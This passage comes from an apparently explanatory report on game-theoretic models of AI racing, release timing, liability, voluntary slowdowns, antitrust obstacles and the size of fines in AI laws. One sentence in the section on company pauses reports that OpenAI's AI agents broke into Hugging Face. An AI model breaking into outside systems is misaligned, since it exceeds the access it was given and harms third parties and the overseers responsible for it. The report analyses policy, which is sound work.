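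Neither approach accounts for the possibility that each additional developer is another source of accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this by varying how the danger depends on the number of labs. If the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab races harder as more join. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may do less capability research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. So a larger field may not be safer, even if Polborn is right that rivals make each other more careful.

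The same paper estimates how much of the danger comes from rivalry itself. It follows three labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a risk of about 4%. The gap arises mainly because the labs compete to be first and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. The share attributed to each cause depends on which one the calculation removes first. Averaged over both orders, the competition to be first accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

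These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The paper assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to match that assumption. It is therefore not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also affect when a developer releases a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release in a first period or wait until a second. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one after one period of harm. A firm that waits can run private tests, which never flag a safe system and catch an unsafe one with probability β. Developers build similar systems that may share flaws,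 so the risks are correlated, with a correlation ρ from 0 to 1. If one firm releases a safe system early and the other follows later, the first keeps a market share k of more than half.

A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and a disaster costs that firm L. The paper concentrates on cases in which an early release loses money on average in the first period, meaning that 1 − λ is less than λL. If tests are perfect, the firms would then do best jointly by waiting. But releasing early can also win market share, which is worth

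$$\delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac12\right),$$

where δ is the weight on the second period. If this gain is larger than the expected first-period loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If it is smaller than the loss but more than half of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Half the loss matters because two firms that release together split the market and therefore the loss.

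Suppose λ is 55%, L and δ are both 1, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The payoffs to one firm are:

| | First mover keeps 80% | Keeps 70% | Keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Releases early alone** | 0.26 | 0.215 | 0.17 |
| **Both wait** | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| **Both release early** | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Waits alone** | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.18 |

The columns differ only in the first-mover advantage. In the first column, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, they face a stag hunt, where they race out of fear and would stop if each trusted the other to wait. In the last, both firms wait even without a rule requiring it.

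Firms also have more reason to race when their technology is similar. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, a similar rival system is probably safe too. The firm is then more likely to face a competitor in the second period, which makes a head start more valuable. If the two systems' risks were independent, the 80% column would become a stag hunt as well.

If tests are imperfect, an early release also provides information that tests cannot. Each firm may then prefer to let the other take the risk and learn from the result, so fewer firms may release early than would maximize their joint profit. With L and δ at 1 and a first mover that keeps 75% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when λ is between 50% and 60%, and too little early release can occur between 60% and about 73%. Above about 73%, both firms wait, which also maximizes their joint profit. These ranges assume that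 firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If each firm releases early because it fears the other will, a race can occur over a wider range.

The percentages are high because L is only 1. If a disaster cost the firm nine times its profit, an early release would lose money on average at any risk above 10%. The firms' joint profit is also a poor guide to the public interest. If a disaster would do enough harm and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when both firms wait, so having few early releases would not be a problem.

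### Why the right liability may not stop the race

Liability law could make firms take account of this harm. Suppose a safe system gives consumers a benefit of C on top of the firm's profit of 1, and a disaster does total damage of D. Choi and colleagues show that a firm with no rivals will time its release as the public would want if

$$L=\frac{D}{1+C}.$$

A firm that receives a quarter of the benefits of a safe system should therefore pay for a quarter of the damage from an unsafe one. If it paid for all the damage, it would wait too long, because it would still receive only a quarter of the benefits.

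Liability that makes a firm without rivals careful enough may be too low when it has a rival. In the table above, a liability of 1 is correct if C is 3 and D is 4. But when the first mover keeps 80% of the market, both firms still release early, although the public would be better off if they waited. Liability would have to exceed about 1.06 to turn that prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and about 1.31 to also remove the race driven by fear. A liability that high would make a firm without rivals too cautious at some levels of risk. For the largest disasters, even the basic condition may be impossible to meet, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

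Choi and colleagues therefore propose combining liability with measures that reduce the first-mover advantage and make systems less similar. They doubt that governments can do either well enough, particularly when fear of missing out leads developers to race in more situations. They think this may justify direct regulation based on risk assessment, and cite the EU's AI Act as an example.

Their model leaves out how much firms invest in making systems safer, and competition may sometimes increase that investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A model that gives wrong answers or misuses a customer's files is a worse product, so fierce competition should push developers to fix many such faults. The paper makes an exception for rare catastrophes, arguing that companies neglect the forward-looking research these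 require. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are consistent with neglect, but they don't by themselves show that rivalry caused it.

A developer may therefore become more careful about faults its customers can see while becoming less careful about dangers they cannot.

### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities usually want more firms in a market, because rivalry lowers prices and encourages innovation. In several of the models, however, more firms could make AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to Choi and colleagues, authorities in Portugal, France, the United Kingdom and Japan have published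 reports on competition in AI models, but none has systematically examined how competition affects safety. The authorities may think safety lies outside their remit, or may be more concerned with helping their countries compete abroad.

The case for mergers has several weaknesses. In the simple example, reducing five developers to two lowers the risk from 44% to 33%, which is still very high. In Polborn's model, the same mergers could make developers more reckless. The models agree most clearly that going from two developers to one reduces risk, but a monopoly would raise prices and give one company great power. Relying on a single system would also mean that one flaw could disrupt many industries at once. The race models do not compare these drawbacks with the reduction in risk.

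Competition policy can be compatible with safety, because it can reduce the value of being first without changing the number of firms. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for models that anyone can download and run, to give customers alternatives to the leader's product. They also want academic researchers to have more computing power and data, so that developers don't all rely on the same methods. A competition authority that wants to help smaller companies might support both measures.

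*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a stronger claim about openness. If every lab published its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. The paper acknowledges that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that publication helps foreign rivals. Its measure of danger covers AI escaping control but not people misusing it, which is one of the main objections to releasing powerful models openly.

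A government could apply a safety rule to every developer without having to choose the right number of firms. In the simple example, a speed limit of 0.1 would keep the risk at 10% whether there were two developers or ten, if they all obeyed it. But with more developers, the authorities would have more to inspect.

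## Can developers slow down together without a law?

A common speed limit lowers the risk only if every developer keeps to it. Whether developers would do so without a law depends largely on how dangerous the race is to them. Developers have called for a joint slowdown many times, and some have paused part of their own work, but none of their public agreements sets a common pace.

### A race against a safety threshold

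*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its accumulated progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass it.

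There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as capability moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

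Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability $A_i$ whose rival has capability $A_j$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}.$$

α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. By assumption, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. When both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. When both pace, developing at speed g to stay on the threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β).

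### When racing is stable and when pacing is

Firms that pace themselves give up growth to avoid danger. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective risk, the constant disaster rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk. A disaster rate of 0.5 reduces the value of a firm's future profits as much as a 0.5 drop in their growth rate does.

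A firm that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, because the rival takes less business from it. Slowing together therefore costs each firm only (1 − g)(α − β). These two costs are the cutoffs in the model's main result:

| Effective risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
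| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, each firm would rather they both race than both slow down, as in the game Deadlock. If they also discount the future heavily enough, no threats or promises between them can prevent a permanent race. Between the cutoffs, the firms face something like a stag hunt. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond immediately.

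Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective risk is 0.9. Slowing down is worthwhile if the firms do it together, because each gives up only 0.5 in growth, but not if one firm does it alone and gives up 1.0.

A constant disaster rate of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster in one unit of time, during which the profits of two racing firms would grow to 2.7 times their starting level. At the lower cutoff, the chance is 39%. Firms with these payoffs would therefore choose to race at levels of danger that the public would presumably find unacceptable, even if they trusted each other completely.

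### Why slowing down alone fails

Only a firm in the lead can reduce the risk by slowing down. If a firm that is level or behind slows down, its rival continues at the same speed, and the risk does not change.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a leader that is on the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. The leader slows to half speed while the follower races, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Meanwhile there is no danger, but the leader's profits stop growing, because the follower's progress reduces them as much as the leader's own progress raises them. The value of the slowdown then depends on what both firms do once they are level.

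The table shows the present value of each firm's future profits at a discount rate of 3, as a multiple of what it currently earns per unit of time. The first two figures for the leader come from the paper, and the rest follow from its formulas.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race from the start** | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| **Leader slows until caught, then both race** | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |
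| **Leader slows until caught, then both pace** | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |
| **Both keep to speed g from the start** | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |

If the follower will race no matter what, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing. Slowing down brings a short period of safety, but the leader loses its lead. If the follower would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down. It needs to be only about 17% sure of this, because it loses little from a brief slowdown if it is wrong.

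That low figure depends on the example's high risk. If the effective risk were below about 0.70, this leader would do better to race than to let the follower catch up, even if the two were certain to pace together afterward. Two firms that were already level could still sustain pacing at that risk, so a leader has more to lose from a voluntary slowdown than the simple cutoffs suggest.

Getting firms to wait for safety to catch up is also harder than keeping them from outrunning it. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold, and the other numbers stay the same. Two evenly matched firms would then pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if a unit is a year. If the wait were longer, each would do better to keep racing. This matters because safeguards do not seem to be keeping up with capabilities now, as Felstead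 (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Faster safety research can make racing unstable. With a constant risk of 0.9, this would happen once g rose above 0.55. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### What the model leaves out

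The model has only two firms. A third firm that raced would soon take the lead and set the level of danger for everyone, so restraint by the other two would achieve little.

In the example above, the two firms also know the risk and agree on it. If one firm put the effective risk at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, both would race, because the less worried firm decides the outcome, as in the simpler games.

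In the model, firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the damage a disaster does to society. Pacing would be harder for leaders who want the fame or power of being first. The model also has no final prize, and a firm that falls behind keeps earning money. If the first developer to reach some level of capability could permanently shut out its rivals, racing would be more tempting than it is in the model.

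In the main version of the model, each firm also sees the other's progress immediately, which makes pacing easier to sustain. The model is stronger evidence that a voluntary slowdown is possible in principle than that the AI industry could achieve one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Appeals to the whole industry have not worked well so far. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no laboratory paused. He thinks this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

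At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a more specific promise to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Each company chose its own levels, and no authority could punish a company for breaking its promise.

Some companies have since made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. A few months later, Felstead reports, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would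 change which company led without giving society a process for deciding what to do next.

Firms would behave this way between the model's two cutoffs, where slowing down together is worthwhile but slowing down alone is not. But a conditional pledge does little to bring about a joint slowdown, because every company can make one and keep it while they all continue to race. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* made this objection in June, calling Anthropic's offer a pledge that never has to be kept, because at least one rival will never slow down.

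A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does so first resembles the threat in grim trigger. Such a threat works badly when nobody expects it to deter one of the developers, because that developer's carelessness releases all the others from their promises.

### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

Requests for restraint became much more frequent in the summer of 2026. By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's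 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not commit their companies to slowing down.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down now so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all mean the same thing by it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about the dangers of systems that developers use internally.

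In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to view the situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, the game is closer to a stag hunt. Martin also points to pressure from investors. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the September calls for restraint.

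A company's public call for a slowdown is weak evidence that it would slow down itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise when its rival slows, whatever the firm itself does. So even a company that intended to race would have reason to urge others to slow down.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an article by a law firm, the companies agreed to:

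- monitor their models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have outside auditors assess it independently
- have an independent committee of the board review the audits and make sure that problems are fixed

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so a company could comply fully and still race. If the results of its audits become public or reach the other signatories, they might still help by giving each company some reason to believe that its rivals are taking care.

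When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. So far the White House has added only deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then. It is therefore too early to judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

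The heads of the companies renewed their requests on November 30. Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, noted that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

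### Pauses by individual companies

Actions that set a company back are better evidence of restraint than calls for it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents. Because both pauses were responses to OpenAI's own failures of control, they show that a developer may stop when its systems misbehave, but not that it would hold back merely because rivals agreed to.

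Anthropic's delay in November is closer to the model's case of one developer slowing down alone. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

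According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research on new capabilities continued during the delay, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If the transfers last, they may matter more than the delay because they change how the company divides its effort.

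The delay also came during a period of very fast progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data a few weeks earlier. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a developer that made no progress for six weeks could still advance further in a year than it had in the previous one.

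Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and that it released new models on September 22 and November 9. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real because, as the post acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But rivals cannot learn from it how much Anthropic has slowed down.

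The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors did not mind the announcement.

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This gap would be consistent with a long wait being too damaging for one company alone but acceptable when its rivals must wait too. It would also be consistent with a company wanting credit for a minor restriction while thinking Congress is unlikely to impose a stricter one.

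Amodei theorizes that careful companies can start a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the same practices. If talented staff and customers favor careful companies, they raise the payoff from cooperating even without a law. However, the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company, and a company may sacrifice much less by adopting a practice that attracts recruits than by giving up a lead. He acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

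### Competition law as an obstacle

Competition law is another obstacle for developers that want to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal without this weighing, whatever the reason for the agreement. An agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models could count as an agreement to limit output.

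The legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. A developer that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to pause. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products.

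Companies can make an agreement work by notifying each other, verifying compliance and punishing breaches, but doing so also creates evidence of the agreement, which puts them at legal risk.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products. A company would still have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

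The September calls soon led to a lawsuit. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that the developers had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim harm to paying subscribers. On Felstead's account of the law, they would have to show that the companies had made an agreement, not just expressed similar opinions in public. A few days before the suit, Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is probably right for what OpenAI does alone, but a binding agreement with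 its competitors would be different.

Courts and regulators are rightly suspicious of such agreements under competition law. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress raises its profits by more (α) than its rival's equal progress lowers them (β), so two firms would never want to slow down together unless they feared a disaster. But if each firm's progress mainly took customers from the other, β would be larger than α. Both firms would then profit from a slowdown even if AI were harmless, and their customers would get worse products. A court or regulator could not easily tell whether firms had agreed to pause because they feared a disaster or because they wanted higher profits.

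Critics of Amodei's plan suspect the second motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, raised a similar objection about fixed costs. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. This objection is an argument for having a legislature set the pace.

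### Could a law simply coordinate developers?

A statute would largely solve the competition-law problem. If Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, Felstead argues, a developer that obeyed would not be conspiring with its competitors. As a smaller step, he suggests that the competition authorities issue guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause before condemning it. Guidance would reduce the legal risk for companies that already wanted to cooperate, but it would not protect them from private lawsuits or give reluctant companies a reason to join.

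Between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, as in other stag hunts, a law might need to do little more than coordinate developers. It can define the pace, set a starting date and apply to everyone at once, none of which executives' public statements do reliably.

In his September essay, Amodei favored regulation because it would also cover companies that are unwilling to cooperate. In the model, a firm that believes the effective risk is below the lower cutoff would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Coordination would not change its behavior, so a law would have to make racing less profitable.

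A compulsory limit would also divide the gains differently from a voluntary slowdown. In a voluntary slowdown, the follower catches up before both firms pace, which gives the leader 0.3699 and the follower 0.4691. If a law held both to speed g from the start, the leader would keep its lead and each would get 0.4000. The leader's higher payoff under the law gives some support to critics who say that leading companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. But both firms would still do better than in a race, where each gets 0.3448. The model doesn't include new companies, so it cannot show how the limit would affect them.

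The law would also weaken the threat of retaliation, which helps sustain a voluntary slowdown. Without a law, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to race too, which reduces its payoff to 0.3448. If the law forbids the rival to respond, the firm would race against a slower competitor. With a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold, its expected payoff would then be 0.4167, about 4% more than from obeying. With a constant risk of 0.6, it would get about 19% more than from obeying. A law that prevents rivals from retaliating therefore has to penalize violations or lift the limit for everyone once one firm breaks it.

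## How strong must a rule be to stop cheating?

If a law stops rivals from retaliating against a developer that cheats, the law's penalty must deter cheating on its own. How large it must be depends on what a developer gains by cheating, which varies with what its rivals do. The maximum fines in current AI laws range from $1 million to billions of dollars. The smallest would not deter a profitable early release even if the developer were certain to be caught.

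### The penalty condition

Let f be the expected penalty, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A developer that cheats on a careful rival gets T − f, compared with R if it obeys the rule. If its rival cheats, it gets P − f by cheating too and S by obeying. Obeying is better in both cases when

$$f>T-R \quad\text{and}\quad f>P-S.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. A player gains 2 by cheating if the other cooperates (T − R) and 1 if the other also cheats (P − S), so the expected penalty has to be above 2. If the authorities caught one cheat in four, the punishment would have to be more than 8.

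The penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by cheating, which may be much less than the harm the cheating does. In this game, a developer that cheats gains 2 and its rival loses 3. In the earlier public goods example, each of ten developers saves 0.7 by not spending on safety, whatever the others do. An expected penalty just above 0.7 would make all ten spend, and each would end up 2 better off.

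A penalty between the two differences changes the game but does not guarantee that both developers follow the rule. The table shows one developer's payoffs in the original game and in a second prisoner's dilemma, where T is 4 and P is 2.

| | First game, no penalty | First game, penalty of 1.5 | Second game, no penalty | Second game, penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheats alone** | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
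| **Both obey** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both cheat** | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Obeys alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both games, the penalty must be above 2 for obeying to be the best choice whatever the rival does. But a penalty of 1.5 turns the first game into chicken and the second into a stag hunt.

In the game of chicken, one likely result is that one developer cheats and gets 3.5 even after paying the penalty, while the other obeys and gets 0. Without the law, both would cheat and get 1 each, so the law leaves the obedient developer worse off. The public may also gain little if the danger depends mainly on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model.

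In the stag hunt, a developer should obey the rule if it thinks its rival is at least 2 − f likely to obey, where f is the penalty. This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1.5 and 20% with a penalty of 1.8, so developers need less trust in each other when the penalty is stronger.

A penalty strong enough to deter cheating against only one kind of rival produces chicken if the gain from cheating is larger against a careful rival (T − R > P − S), and a stag hunt if it is larger against a cheating one (P − S > T − R). The first case describes developers who cut corners mainly to take a lead, and the second describes those who do so mainly for fear of falling behind. Such a penalty therefore works better when developers act out of fear, especially if inspections also reassure each developer about the others.

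Even a penalty too weak to change a single round can help if the game repeats. Under grim trigger, cooperation in the first game is possible when the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{T-R-f}{T-P}.$$

With no penalty, this threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 0.8 lowers it to 0.3, so the law and the threat of retaliation can together deter developers that neither would deter alone. Once the penalty exceeds 1, however, a developer whose rival cheats does better to obey than to cheat as well. The threat of permanent mutual cheating is then no longer believable, and developers would need some other threat.

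When developers can choose how much care to take, a flat fine also gives a developer that breaks the limit no reason to stay close to it. In the earlier speed example, a developer whose four rivals kept to a speed limit of 0.1 did best at a speed of 0.35. If a flat fine is too small to keep this developer at 0.1, its best speed is still 0.35. A fine that grew with the excess speed would give the developer a reason to break the limit by less.

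### Fines in current laws

The EU's AI Act sets some of the largest penalties. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

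Suppose a developer has a turnover of $65 billion a year, so that the maximum fine is $1.95 billion. By skipping required safety work, it can release a model a month early and add 10% to that month's revenue, or about $540 million. The fine deters it if

$$\text{probability of punishment}>\frac{0.54}{1.95}\approx 28\%.$$

These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum fine, the probability of punishment would have to exceed 83%. If only half of the extra revenue were profit, a probability of 14% would be enough. If the early release added 10% to revenue for four months, the gain would be about $2.2 billion, and the maximum fine would not deter the developer even if punishment were certain. A lead that lasted for years could be worth much more.

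The 28% is the same for companies of any size, because both the gain and the fine are proportional to revenue. This is an advantage of setting fines as a percentage of turnover, since a fixed maximum fine deters companies less as they grow.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a fixed maximum penalty per violation. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, the law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and defines those with annual revenue above $500 million as large developers. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document,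 failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and breaking the company's own published safety framework.

A developer with a turnover of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Even for a developer with a turnover of $500 million, a 10% increase in one month's revenue is worth about $4.2 million. Unless the state could prove many separate violations, a maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter either company from an early release that broke its framework. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a committee document, *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). A $10 million fine would have deterred the smaller developer if the chance of punishment were above about 42%, but it would not have deterred the larger one.

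The fine is also small compared with the disasters the law is meant to prevent. The statute, as given in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

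A fine of $1 million could still be enough to enforce some of the law's requirements. Publishing a document or reporting an incident may cost a developer very little, so a small penalty can outweigh the gain from skipping it. Following a safety framework costs much more when it delays a product. A developer can also avoid penalties by writing a less demanding framework.

Companies that break the law risk more than fines. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law and that a violation could also damage a company's reputation. Whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates against them. If this makes employees feel safer reporting violations, punishment becomes more likely, but a fine of at most $1 million may be too small to deter a company even if punishment is certain.

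New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's penalties, these are too small to offset the gain from an early release in the example.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

Higher fines would solve part of this problem, but they would not deter developers from risking the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can gain $540 million from an early release that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for the public. But even if the law makes the developer liable for all the damage, the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. Its expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the $540 million gain, so it does better to release. Raising the liability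 further would not change this, and the worst disasters might leave no court to impose it.

A fine for skipping a safety test does not have this problem, because the authorities can impose it before any harm occurs and it can be small enough to pay. If they caught half of all violations, a fine above $1.08 billion would deter the release in this example.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The authorities do not have to show that an unlicensed model is dangerous. They would almost certainly notice a public release, though secret training or internal use would be harder to detect. They can also punish a developer by suspending its licence. If a suspension wiped out a month's revenue, the developer with a turnover of $65 billion would lose $5.4 billion, which would deter the early release if the chance of punishment were above 10%. But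 a suspension would also hurt every customer that relies on the model, so a developer might doubt that the government would impose one.

Mandatory testing before release reduces what developers gain by rushing, because none can get ahead by skipping tests that all must complete. Developers could still race to reach the testing stage, and they could do the tests badly unless someone checked the quality of the work.

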